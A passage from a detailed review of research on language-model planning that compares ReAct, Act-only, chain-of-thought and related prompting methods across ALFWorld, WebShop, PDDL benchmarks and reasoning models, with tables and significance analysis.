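GPT-4-0613's scores of 8% and 4% represent four and two correct purchases. When nearly every attempt fails, most differences between prompts disappear, as they did with GPT-3.5-Turbo in TravelPlanner. GPT-4o may be an exception. On a second set of 500 requests, it scored 8% with Act-only prompting and 4% with ReAct, so the Act-only score was about twice as high both times.

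Bhambri and colleagues did not have the original list of requests and drew new ones at random. They suggest that the new requests may have been less similar to the exemplar, and they count the low scores as further evidence that ReAct depends on similarity. This is unconvincing because the original prompt had just one exemplar for 500 varied requests, so few of those can have resembled it closely. Rozanov and Rei used the same exemplar with 100 requests and five open models, and ReAct succeeded 26% of the time on average, ranging from 19% to 34% by model. Some other difference in the set-up probably lowered all of Bhambri and colleagues' scores.

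### Do thoughts have to come between actions?

In ALFWorld, alternating thoughts with actions seems to matter little. Moving all the thoughts to the beginning raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's score by 19 points and GPT-3.5-Instruct's by 11, from 50.7% to 61.9%. GPT-4-0613 gained 13 points and Claude lost about 7. Only GPT-3.5-Turbo's gain is clearly larger than chance, and the other changes, including Claude's loss, could be due to chance.

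GPT-3.5-Instruct's improvement from putting thoughts first is less certain than it appears. Its ReAct score rose from 44.7% in the 2024 version to 50.7% in the journal version, while its scores with altered prompts were the same wherever both versions reported them. The change, which may have been a correction, reduced the benefit of putting thoughts first from 17 points to 11. An 11-point benefit is slightly less than two standard errors.

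Kim and colleagues' results also suggest that the position of the thoughts makes little difference in ALFWorld, where their agents did about as well with one plan at the start as with ReAct. The position mattered more in ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory for school science experiments. Llama 3.1 8B completed 27.5% of the tasks with ReAct but only 14.7% with a plan at the start, while the other three models lost less than two percentage points. Kim and colleagues think that weaker models struggle to remember and follow the initial plan.

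These results are evidence against the need to interleave thoughts with actions, but not against planning in words. An opening thought to find the apple, take it and put it on the side table still splits the goal into subgoals. The agent still chooses its commands one at a time and reads the game's response to each. It starts with an outline, not a complete plan in the PlanBench sense.

The best way to judge whether planning in words helps is to compare the opening thoughts with Act-only prompting. With opening thoughts, GPT-3.5-Instruct rose from 44.0% to 61.9%, or 24 more games, which is too large a gain to be chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo gained 12 points and Claude gained 7, but GPT-4-0613 lost 30. So three of the four models did better with a written outline, even though Bhambri and colleagues present the opening thoughts mainly as evidence against ReAct.

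The outline is also easy to write in advance for ALFWorld tasks. To heat an object and put it somewhere, the agent follows the same subgoals in the same order wherever the object is, and only the agent's actions change the house. Bhambri and colleagues acknowledge that their alteration would not work in an environment that changes by itself. It would also work poorly for a task in which an early discovery changes what the agent should do next, such as a question whose first answer determines the next search.

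### Does it matter what the thoughts say?

If the advice in the thoughts helps, replacing it with an empty placebo phrase should lower the score. With the placebo, Claude's score fell from 56.6% to 30%, or from 34 games to 18. This drop is about three standard errors, so the content evidently mattered for Claude. GPT-3.5-Instruct's score fell by about 10 points, which could be chance. GPT-3.5-Turbo and both versions of GPT-4 scored slightly higher with the placebo than with ReAct.

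Bhambri and colleagues treat the stable or higher scores as evidence that the models hardly use the content of the thoughts. But GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-0613 did worse with ReAct than with Act-only prompting, so there was no benefit for the placebo to remove. Claude and GPT-3.5-Instruct, the two models that did better with ReAct, scored below their Act-only level with the placebo. The numbers are small, but this is what one would expect if the content produced whatever gain there was.

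Claude's other results fit the same pattern. It scored between 46.6% and 56.6% with all four prompts whose thoughts described what to do next, including those that moved this advice to the beginning or reordered the sentences. It scored 30% both with the placebo and when the thoughts only explained why an action had failed.

The test with reversed sentences cannot show whether an agent uses its thoughts, because its scores would barely change in either case. The altered exemplar puts "Now I find an apple" after "Next, I need to take the apple" instead of before it. Bhambri and colleagues say beforehand that such a change should not affect an agent if the meaning stays the same, but when the scores barely moved, they took this as a sign that the agents were ignoring the thoughts.

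The result with failed actions has a similar problem. Bhambri and colleagues describe the failures as a weaker form of guidance and stress that most models did better with them than with ReAct. But the printed exemplar contains no thoughts, so the natural comparison is with Act-only prompting. Relative to Act-only, GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude gained between 3 and 10 points, while GPT-4-0613 lost 10. All of these differences could be due to chance.

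Kim and colleagues tested the content of thoughts more directly by changing a thought and measuring how likely the agent was to take each possible next action. They stopped one game just after the agent had opened a microwave to heat an apple. With no thought, Llama 3.1 8B already gave the heating command the highest probability, but it also gave some probability to putting the apple down or going elsewhere. A relevant thought made the heating command more likely, while two incorrect thoughts made inappropriate commands more likely. Over all 134 games, the average entropy of the agent's choice fell from 1.23 without thoughts to 0.30 with ReAct. Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the possible actions, so the thoughts made it more decisive, which helps only if the thoughts are right. The agent lost some games only without thoughts and others only with them.

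*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) describes a test in which an agent decides whether to move a file that may be locked. The researchers wrote pairs of histories that differed in whether the file was locked, then gave the agent the reasoning from the other history in the pair. With its own reasoning, the agent never moved the locked file. Given reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104.

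In a harder version, the history gives the lock's initial state and then changes it once, so the agent has to work out the current state. Without reasoning, one model moved the file 98 times when it was locked and 13 times when it was not, which suggests that it relied on the outdated value. With reasoning, the counts were 7 and 12. Reasoning greatly reduced the wrong moves because it updated the state, which is one of the three jobs a written step can do in planning. These are small models trained to reason, so the result doesn't show that GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 used their thoughts in the same way.

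Researchers disagree about which content works best. Rozanov and Rei had agents repeat the goal, record their location and possessions, write ordinary thoughts, or do some combination of these. These are the average success rates of five open models:

| What the agent writes before each action | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51% | 19% |
| Thought | 58% | 26% |
| Goal | 63% | 24% |
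| State | 51% | 31% |
| Goal and thought | 65% | 18% |
| State and thought | 58% | 18% |
| Goal, state and thought | 66% | 28% |

In ALFWorld, repeating the goal helped at least as much as a free-form thought, perhaps because an agent can lose track of its instructions during a long game. In WebShop, thoughts helped when they were the only addition but lowered the score when the agent also wrote just the goal or just the state. Rozanov and Rei's claim that thoughts harm performance in WebShop therefore holds only for those combinations.

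Kim and colleagues got a different result with Llama 3.1 8B in ALFWorld, where reflecting on how the situation related to the goal scored 60.5%, compared with 29.1% for ReAct. Repeating the goal scored 20.9%, stating the situation 28.4%, and doing both 29.9%. Their exemplar included a reflection before each of its six actions, while the ReAct exemplar had only three thoughts. Frequency alone is unlikely to explain the gain, because the agents that only stated the goal and the situation did about as well as ReAct.

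### How closely must the exemplars match the task?

Bhambri and colleagues call the dependence on exemplars a key result. They changed ReAct's exemplars in six ways:

| ReAct exemplars | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-3.5-Instruct | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4-0613 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, both of the same type as the task | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms for objects and places | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
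| Different destination, repeated useless actions | 30.0 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 46.6 |
| Shortest possible solution | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50.0 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| One exemplar of every type | 32.0 | too long | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50.0 |
| One of the same type, one of another | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 60.0 |
| Both of another type | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

GPT-3.5-Turbo fell from 27.6% to 1.6% in the synonym test, but the drop may not be due to synonyms alone, because the printed prompt also contains garbled words. Calling a cabinet a "cupboard" in the exemplars should not confuse an agent that understands the task. However, someone appears to have replaced "pen" with "ballpointpen" wherever those letters occurred, which turned the command "open" into "oballpointpen". Similarly, "potato" became "saucepanato". The exemplar therefore shows an impossible command for opening a refrigerator, and an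 agent that copied it could not look inside anything closed. The same error appears in the prompts of both versions of the study.

GPT-3.5-Instruct lost only 3 points in this test and Claude only 7, even with the garbled command. Claude won only four fewer games out of 60 with the synonyms and six fewer with the changed destination, though Bhambri and colleagues write that both had a severe effect on it. With the changed destination, no model's score fell by more than chance could explain.

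In the bottom row, where both exemplars came from another type of task, every model scored between 0% and 6.6%. Scores also fell, though less, when all the thoughts came first, with GPT-3.5-Turbo dropping from 46.6% to 10.4%. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the exemplars and can barely generalise, so anyone writing a ReAct prompt has to supply examples specific to each problem.

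There is a simpler explanation for much of this collapse. The prompt contains no list of commands, so the agent learns them from the exemplars. The researchers paired the task types in a fixed way:

| Task | Type of both exemplars | Command missing from that type |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Examine | Put |
| Clean | Cool | Clean |
| Heat | Put | Heat |
| Cool | Put two objects | Cool |
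| Examine | Clean | Use the lamp |
| Put two objects somewhere | Heat | None |

For five of the six types, the exemplars did not show the command that completes the task or one of its main steps. Even an agent that planned perfectly would have had to guess the wording the game accepts for that command. The *Self-Generated In-Context Examples* agent also learns the commands only from exemplars, which it selects partly by task type, starting from three human-provided records per type.

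The milder changes fit this explanation. With one matching exemplar and one from another type, GPT-3.5-Instruct fell to 17.9%, but the other models stayed within 7 points of their original scores. A prompt with six exemplars, one of each type, also did about as well as one with two matching exemplars. So for ALFWorld, a person could write six exemplars once and use them for every task instead of writing examples for each problem. But the matching exemplar came last in that prompt, and GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse when that exemplar came earlier.

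Two other tests avoid the problem of missing commands. In one, GPT-3.5-Instruct saw exemplars of placing one object and then had to place two. Its success rate dropped from 52% to 9%, even though it had every command it needed and only had to repeat the procedure. This is better evidence of poor generalisation than the collapse in the table, and it resembles the failures on taller towers in Blocksworld. However, it is a single result with one older model, and ALFWorld has few games of each type.

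In the other test, the exemplars showed how to heat an object and put it somewhere, but the agent only had to put an object somewhere. The success rate fell from 18% to 0%, even though leaving out the heating ought to be easy. The drop is difficult to interpret because 18% is already surprisingly low for the simplest type of task, given that this model won about half of all its games with ReAct.

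Newer models may depend less on having exemplars that match the task. Kim and colleagues print what they call their complete set of exemplars, and it contains only one for ALFWorld, in which the agent puts a spray bottle on a toilet. It seems likely that they used this exemplar for all six task types, in which case most of the games were of a different type from the exemplar. GPT-4o with ReAct won 85.1% of the games. They did not compare this with results from matching exemplars.

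Similarity between the exemplars and the task can explain why both ReAct and Act-only agents win many games. Even if it were essential, though, it could not explain ReAct's original advantage over Act-only prompting, because the exemplars matched the task equally well in both conditions. Testing whether thoughts help only when the exemplars match would also require Act-only runs with mismatched exemplars, which Bhambri and colleagues do not report.

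## How do the prompts compare when every action is checked?

Most studies test either chain-of-thought or ReAct prompting, each with its own tasks and scoring, so the reported gains are hard to compare. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues ran both, along with seven other methods, on the same 50 tasks and used VAL to check every action. They chose four models without special training in long reasoning: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. All the prompts were zero-shot, so similarity between examples and tasks cannot explain any gains.

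### Planning first or acting at once

The tasks come from five domains, with ten tasks in each. Blocksworld, Logistics and Gripper are standard domains. In Gripper, a robot with two grippers carries balls between rooms. The researchers wrote the other two domains, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. In LoadBalancing, the planner distributes web traffic among servers with limited capacity, and in Hospital, it places patients in suitable clean beds. Two tasks in each domain have no solution. The shortest plans for the other 40 tasks range from 2 to 63 actions.

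Each task exists as a PDDL file that the models never see. GPT-5 translated the files into English, and the researchers checked the translations by hand.

In the offline regime, the model receives the full task description and returns either a complete plan or the word "UNSOLVABLE". In the online regime, the agent starts with only a short instruction and a set of tools. Some tools provide information, such as an overview of the task, the rules for each action or the current state. Another tool carries out a single action, and the last one ends the run, with the agent claiming either that it has reached the goal or that the goal cannot be reached. After a successful action, the agent receives only a confirmation, so it has to use an information tool to see the new state.

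One of the LoadBalancing tasks shows how the environment handles mistakes. The agent has to move all the traffic to one server and switch the other off. If it names a piece of traffic that doesn't exist, the environment returns an error and the run continues. If it tries to switch off a server that still carries traffic, the action violates a precondition and the run fails.

Six offline prompts and three kinds of online agent, each tried once with four models on 50 tasks, make 1,800 runs.

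### Why an agent should be able to match a planner

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues prove that for every offline planner there is an online agent that does at least as well, by showing how to build one. The agent first makes four information calls, for the overview, the objects, the action rules and the current state, which together determine the task. It then does whatever the offline planner would do with that description, without interacting with the environment. If the result is "UNSOLVABLE", the agent reports that. Otherwise it carries out the plan one action at a time. The online simulator uses the same rules and initial state as the offline validator, so a plan that is valid offline also works online.

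The argument holds only if the budget of calls is large enough. The environment allows three calls for every action in the shortest plan, with a minimum of 20. That was enough to run every successful offline plan in the experiment, and it is also enough to look at the state before each action of a shortest plan.

The theorem shows what some agent could do, but not that a ReAct prompt will produce that agent. A model could write a whole plan in its first thought, but nothing makes it do so, and its instruction is to propose one action at a time. The theorem does imply that if an agent scores lower than the same model planning offline, the online environment did not make the task impossible for the agent.

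### Results for complete plans

The table gives the percentage of the 40 solvable tasks that each model solved. The first six methods are offline and the last three are online.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Flash-Lite | Flash | Average | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 57.5 | 25.0 | 45.0 | 35.0 | 1,500 |
| Zero-shot chain of thought | 27.5 | 77.5 | 22.5 | 62.5 | 47.5 | 4,300 |
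| Plan-and-Solve | 17.5 | 75.0 | 22.5 | 65.0 | 45.0 | 2,900 |
| Step-Back | 20.0 | 57.5 | 20.0 | 57.5 | 38.8 | 3,000 |
| Self-Refine | 7.5 | 57.5 | 22.5 | 50.0 | 34.4 | 7,100 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 17.5 | 42.5 | 15.0 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 32,300 |
| ReAct | 7.5 | 40.0 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 23.1 | 25,600 |
| Reflexion | 7.5 | 35.0 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 20.6 | 28,700 |
| ReAct with a critic | 0.0 | 35.0 | 10.0 | 32.5 | 19.4 | 45,100 |

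Chain-of-thought prompting raised GPT-4o's success rate from 57.5% to 77.5%, the best result in the study, and GPT-4o-mini's from 12.5% to 27.5%. Gemini 2.0 Flash gained 17.5 percentage points, while Flash-Lite solved one fewer task, falling from 25.0% to 22.5%.

Stechly and colleagues found almost no gain when they gave GPT-4 the same instruction. Their problems had up to 20 blocks, whereas the Blocksworld tasks here need at most 14 actions and were given to GPT-4o, a newer model. The instruction may help with small problems but stop helping as the problems get larger.

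Plan-and-Solve did almost as well as chain-of-thought prompting with two thirds of the tokens. In its first call, the model must list four to ten subgoals or ordering constraints without giving any actions, so the method tests fairly directly whether breaking down the goal helps. GPT-4o solved one task fewer than with chain-of-thought prompting, and Gemini 2.0 Flash solved one more. For these two models, a list of subgoals seems to have helped about as much as free-form reasoning. It helped GPT-4o-mini less. That model solved two more tasks with Plan-and-Solve than with direct prompting, and six more with chain of thought.

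Step-Back prompting also starts with a list, but of constraints that apply throughout the task. It didn't help GPT-4o, and on average it scored six points lower than Plan-and-Solve. The difference is only ten tasks out of 160, so it is weak evidence that listing subgoals is more useful than listing constraints.

Depending on the prompt, between 46% and 64% of the plans for solvable tasks contained an illegal action, and these plans accounted for 89% of all offline failures. Far fewer plans were legal throughout but missed the goal. This explains why Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own draft, had so little effect. The researchers limited the criticism to misspelt names, wrong arguments and formatting, so it could not remove an action whose preconditions failed.

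In Tree of Thoughts, the model writes several possible continuations of a plan, scores them and develops the best ones. In this test, the model wrote three continuations of one to three actions each, rated them from 0 to 10 and kept the two best partial plans. It repeated this six times, then completed the better plan. Tree of Thoughts used about 22 times as many tokens as direct prompting and lowered the score of every model except GPT-4o-mini.

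Two features of this version may have hurt its performance. The prompts call only for actions and scores, so the model cannot reason in words before giving either. The scores also come from the model rather than VAL, so the search can keep a partial plan that already contains an illegal action. The result is evidence against this form of search, but it is weak evidence about search that checks each step properly.

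The choice of model mattered more than the choice of prompt. Gemini 2.0 Flash with direct prompting solved 45.0% of the tasks at about 0.03 cents each. GPT-4o-mini with chain-of-thought prompting solved 27.5% and cost about four times as much.

### Why none of the gains is statistically secure

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues compared five prompts with direct prompting on four models, making 20 comparisons. If each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, about one would look significant even if no prompt had any effect. They therefore applied the Holm correction, under which no result counts as significant unless the smallest of the 20 p-values is at most 0.05/20, or 0.25%.

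The test compares two prompts using only the tasks that one solved and the other failed. With GPT-4o, chain-of-thought prompting solved nine tasks that direct prompting failed, and failed one that direct prompting solved. If the two prompts were equally good, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as nine to one would occur about 2% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold but well above the 0.25% required here. The smallest gain that would pass is ten tasks out of 40, or 25 points, with no losses, and no prompt gained more than 20 points.

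A test this strict can easily miss a real improvement. If chain-of-thought prompting really helps GPT-4o as much as it did in this sample, the improvement would meet the 0.25% threshold in only about one in five new samples of 40 tasks. Each sample would need roughly 100 tasks for the improvement to meet the threshold four times in five.

Three comparisons were significant at the 5% level before correction: chain of thought with both GPT-4o models, and Plan-and-Solve with Gemini 2.0 Flash. Chain of thought helped three of the four models, and across all four it solved 76 of 160 tasks, compared with 56 for direct prompting. The correction is applied to each model separately and doesn't account for this agreement, although the models attempted the same tasks and so are not four independent experiments. Chain-of-thought prompting seems more likely than not to have helped the stronger models,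 but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

### Results for agents

All four models did worse online than offline. ReAct with GPT-4o had the highest online score, 40.0%, but ReAct scored 5 to 17.5 points below direct prompting across the four models. The significance tests compared methods only within the same regime, so they don't cover the gap between offline and online. However, the 95% intervals for GPT-4o's best method in each regime don't overlap (65% to 90% offline and 25% to 55% online).

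Illegal actions ended 67% of ReAct's runs on solvable tasks. The agents' instruction advised them to check the state when unsure, but only 6.4% of their actions followed a state query made since the previous action. An agent could keep track of the state without queries because every action has a predictable result, but these agents evidently did not do so well enough.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues point out that a lack of queries cannot fully explain the gap, since offline planners make no queries. They suspect that the agent is overconfident and commits to an action before it has a complete plan, based on beliefs that it seldom checks. The results by domain are consistent with this. Averaged over all methods, the gap was largest in Blocksworld (23 points), where a poor early move blocks later ones, and smallest in Gripper (9 points), where long plans repeat a simple pattern.

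Another possible explanation is that some agents planned with less information than the offline models had. An offline prompt contains the whole initial state, while an online agent has to request it. In 58% of the runs in which an agent acted at all, it never queried the state and had to rely largely on the summary in the task overview. That summary includes everything the agent needs for the server task described above, but the summaries of larger tasks may leave facts out. Failing to request available information is still a mistake, but a different one from ordering known actions badly.

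Neither extension of ReAct performed better than ReAct itself. The first, Reflexion, normally reviews a failed attempt before trying again. In this test a failed action ended the run, so the researchers had Reflexion write lessons only after malformed calls, which makes this a poor test of the original method. The second extension added a critic, a second call to the same model that approved or rejected each proposed action. The critic barely changed the rate of illegal actions, and 15% of its runs on solvable tasks used up their call budget because every rejection counted as a call.

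Agents were also expensive, since each new call includes all the earlier thoughts, calls and replies. With GPT-4o, a ReAct run cost about 11 cents on average, while chain-of-thought prompting cost under 2 cents and solved almost twice as many tasks.

### What happens when an agent can recover

Ending the run after one illegal action makes sense as a safety requirement, because in a real hospital or data centre such an action might be dangerous or impossible to undo. But the rule also removes the main advantage ReAct should have, which is that the agent can read the environment's reply and change course. The agent can't use the reply it would learn most from, the one to its illegal action, because the run is already over. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues acknowledge that reporting illegal actions without ending the run would favour online agents.

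The rule left ReAct little chance of scoring higher, but it can't explain why ReAct scored below direct prompting, because an illegal action also invalidates an offline plan. ReAct solved 37 of the 160 tasks, and illegal actions ended about 107 of its other runs. It would have needed to recover and succeed in about 18% of those runs to match direct prompting, and about 36% to match chain-of-thought prompting.

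An earlier benchmark, AutoPlanBench, lets the agent try something else after an illegal action. Stein, Fišer and colleagues (2023) describe its simulator, which also uses VAL, in *Automating the Generation of Prompts for LLM-based Action Choice in PDDL Planning*. When an action is illegal, the simulator leaves the state unchanged and reports which precondition failed, for example that a truck is not at the place it is supposed to leave. The agent may take up to twice as many steps as a plan found by a conventional planning program. As in the newer study, a successful action returns only a confirmation, and the agent can ask for the current state.

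The 2025 version of the study used the same release of GPT-4o as Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. Each prompt contained one small solved example from the domain. The table gives the number of tasks solved. The figures in the first two rows are averages over five runs.

| Tasks | Direct | Chain of thought | Act-only | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 260 small tasks in 13 domains | 100 | 125 | 174 | 194 |
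| 80 larger tasks in four of those domains | 29 | 17 | 55 | 66 |
| 675 planning competition tasks | not tested | 66 | not tested | 179 |

ReAct did best here, although it did worse than both direct and chain-of-thought prompting in the stricter study. It solved 75% of the small tasks, compared with 48% for chain-of-thought prompting and 38% for direct prompting.

Comparing the four conditions also separates the effect of thoughts from that of acting with feedback. Adding thoughts produced 25 more solutions when the model wrote whole plans and 20 more when it acted step by step. Acting with feedback produced 74 more without thoughts and 69 more with them, about three times the gain from thoughts. In Rovers, one of the 13 domains, the model solved none of the 20 tasks by writing a whole plan and 18 by acting, with or without thoughts. In Depot, which combines transport with stacking crates,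 thoughts and feedback both helped. The model solved 5 tasks with either one alone and 13 with both.

ReAct's high score therefore comes mostly from something it shares with Act-only prompting. The simulator's messages are also more helpful than ALFWorld's because they state the exact condition the agent has to fix.

On the larger tasks, chain-of-thought prompting produced 17 solutions, compared with 29 for direct prompting. This is further evidence that the benefits of chain-of-thought depend on problem size. ReAct did much better, perhaps because the simulator corrected it along the way.

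The rule that an illegal action ends the run is probably a major reason why the two studies disagree, but they also differ in other ways. Stein and colleagues used different tasks, included a solved example, and gave their agents the complete initial state at the start, so the agents didn't have to request it. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues leave open whether their agents would recover from an illegal action. An experiment that changed only the rule for illegal actions would show how much it matters.

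The two scores also measure different abilities. AutoPlanBench counts a run as a success if the agent reaches the goal in time, however many illegal actions it tries on the way. That standard is reasonable for a computer game or a program that can test commands safely, but not for a system that must never attempt a forbidden action. A good score also doesn't mean that the tasks were difficult, since breadth-first search, which tries all possible plans from shortest to longest, solved 258 of the 260 small tasks.

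### Feedback without an advantage in Blocksworld

ReAct does not always do better when it can recover from invalid actions. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, study how misleading names in a planning task affect models. Before changing the names, they tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, on 250 ordinary instances of each task. After an illegal action, the agent was told that the action was invalid and could continue, up to a total of 20 steps.

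| Task with its original names | Model | Whole plan, zero-shot | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | DeepSeek-R1 | 83% | 99% |
| Unlock | o4-mini | 93% | 99% |
| Blocksworld | DeepSeek-R1 | 89% | 64% |
| Blocksworld | o4-mini | 92% | 84% |

In Unlock, the agent walks through a small grid, picks up a key and opens a door. The environment reports the agent's position after each step, so the model doesn't have to track it through a long series of turns and moves. A wrong turn is also easy to reverse.

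In Blocksworld, the agent received the complete state after every action but still did worse than when it planned everything in advance. The 20-step limit may be partly responsible. Blocksworld problems of this size can require up to 16 actions, so an agent that had to dismantle a badly built tower could run out of steps. Choosing actions one at a time may also make a bad start more likely. The same models did slightly better than with a single advance plan when they could replace the whole plan up to twice if told it had failed. DeepSeek-R1 then scored 92% and o4-mini 96%. Models can evidently plan ahead and still use feedback, and ReAct is only one way to provide it.

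The pattern remained when a specially trained model selected deceptive new names. In Blocksworld, ReAct fell to 16% and 20%, compared with 33% and 40% for zero-shot plans. In Unlock, ReAct kept its lead, with 53% and 40% compared with 14% and 16% for zero-shot plans.

### Matching a reference plan

*DisasterBench* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2026) compares the prompts on 233 tasks with 14 newer models, some of them reasoning models. Each task describes an aim, such as assessing flood damage. The model has to choose from 26 software tools, put them in order and connect the output of one to the input of the next. The benchmark scores plans without running the tools, and counts a plan as correct only if every tool, parameter and connection matches a reference plan that experts have checked.

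| Prompt | Average over 14 models | Approximate calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 44.9% | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 51.4% | 1 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 46.9% | 24 |
| ReAct | 54.3% | 2.5 |

In this benchmark, a ReAct agent chooses one tool at a time and reasons between choices. No tool runs, so the agent gets no new information and cannot discover a mistake. It is therefore still an offline planner, in the terms of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues. Its score measures how well alternating between reasoning and choosing works without feedback.

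Both prompts beat direct prompting with 12 of the 14 models. ReAct's average lead over chain of thought is mostly due to one model, DeepSeek-V3.2, which scored 57.9% with direct prompting but only 36.1% with chain of thought. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between free-form reasoning and the required output format, because when they enforced the format through the model's API, they found that its reasoning had not become worse. Without that model, ReAct leads by only 1.1 points. ReAct helped the smallest models most. Ministral-14B, for example, scored 20.2% with direct prompting, 33.5% with chain of thought and 50.6% with ReAct.

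A valid plan that differs from the reference plan would count as wrong here, so these percentages are not comparable with the rates of valid plans in the other studies. The prompts can still be compared with each other because they were all scored against the same reference plans. That comparison suggests that written reasoning helps modestly and, like the smaller study, gives little reason to spend the extra computation on Tree of Thoughts.

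### Recognising that no plan exists

A competent planner should also notice when a goal can't be reached. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues made their ten unsolvable tasks by altering solvable ones. In one, a package's destination city has no truck. In another, the goal is a circular tower of blocks.

The models recognised impossible tasks in only 32 of 360 runs (8.9%), with similar rates offline (9.2%) and online (8.3%). They did so in 6 of 40 runs with chain-of-thought prompting and 2 of 40 with direct prompting, too few to tell the prompts apart. In 1,440 runs on solvable tasks, they wrongly called a task impossible only once, so when they did say a task was impossible, they were nearly always right.

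The wording of the offline prompts may have contributed. They include instructions for declaring a task unsolvable, but they also instruct an unsure model to "make the safest progress" with actions it can justify. Such a model could reasonably interpret this as a request for a plan.

More than half of the successful offline detections came from one Gripper task, in which neither gripper is free at the start and neither holds a ball, so the robot can never pick anything up. In this task, 13 of 24 offline runs recognised that the task was impossible, compared with 9 of 216 on the other nine tasks combined. The models could apparently spot an obstacle to the first step, but rarely one later in the plan.

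The agent did not recognise the Gripper task as impossible in any of the 12 online runs. Trying to pick up a ball in that task breaks a precondition, which ends the run before the agent can draw any conclusion from the failure. Under AutoPlanBench's rule, the agent would have learned that the gripper was not free and could then have considered whether it could ever become free.

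## Do the prompts still matter for models trained to reason?

Most of the experiments so far used models that answer immediately unless prompted to reason first. Leading developers now train their main models to reason before answering. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was the first widely used model of this kind. A reasoning model writes intermediate steps without exemplars or instructions, so a user who adds "Let's think step by step" is asking for something it already does.

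### Learning the steps in training

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write steps without changing its weights. To make a reasoning model, a developer changes the weights. In a typical form of reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. Nobody has to demonstrate the steps. OpenAI has not published the details for o1, and the account of its workings in *Planning in Strawberry Fields* is partly speculative.

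The resulting reasoning is much longer. Wei and colleagues' exemplars contained a few sentences, while o1-mini wrote thousands of tokens even on small Blocksworld problems. It can also include search and correction, as when the model tries an action that turns out to block the goal and then goes back to an earlier state. Reinforcement learning makes this behavior more common when it leads to more correct answers.

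Results for reasoning models neither confirm nor refute the claims about prompts, because those claims compare two prompts given to the same model. Replacing GPT-4 with o1 changes the weights, the training data and the amount of reasoning, even if the prompt stays the same. If o1 solves more problems, that doesn't show that chain-of-thought prompting helped GPT-4, or change the finding that GPT-4 failed on taller towers of blocks in 2024. Such a result does bear on whether a language model can plan by writing out steps at all, which the theorems about transformers left open.

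### From o1 to competition problems

On PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems, GPT-4 produced valid plans about a third of the time. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* reports a large improvement with o1-preview, but only on small problems with familiar names.

| Problems | Valid plans by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 52.8% |
| Blocksworld with random names | 37.3% |
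| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 23.6% |

GPT-4 had never exceeded 9% on Mystery Blocksworld, so the gain there was also large. Like GPT-4, o1-preview did much worse as the problems grew (last row). It also explicitly recognised only 27% of the unsolvable Blocksworld problems and wrote a complete plan for 54% of them.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities*, add that o1's queries were slow and expensive, and that their cost was hard to predict. In a case study, other ways of using computation on each problem did just as well for the same price, so part of o1's advantage may have come from how much computation it used. Valmeekam and colleagues raised its scores further by building it into a larger system.

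Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, first published in November 2025 and since updated with newer models. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new problems in each, to reduce the risk that the models had seen them in training. The domains include Blocksworld, with up to 477 blocks, Sokoban, in which an agent pushes boxes around a grid, and Rovers, in which planetary vehicles collect samples and send back data. Each model had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked the plans. Three conventional planning programs attempted the same problems, with 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per problem.

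| Planner or model | Standard names, solved out of 360 | Random names, solved out of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| DecStar (planning program) | 227 | 227 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planning program) | 234 | 234 |

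Scorpion Maidu won the competition's track for finding any valid plan, regardless of length. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more problems, but the results for each domain show that neither is better overall:

| Domain, 45 problems each | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 21 | 25 | 18 |
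| Miconic | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 30 | 45 | 44 |
| Transport | 33 | 30 | 34 |

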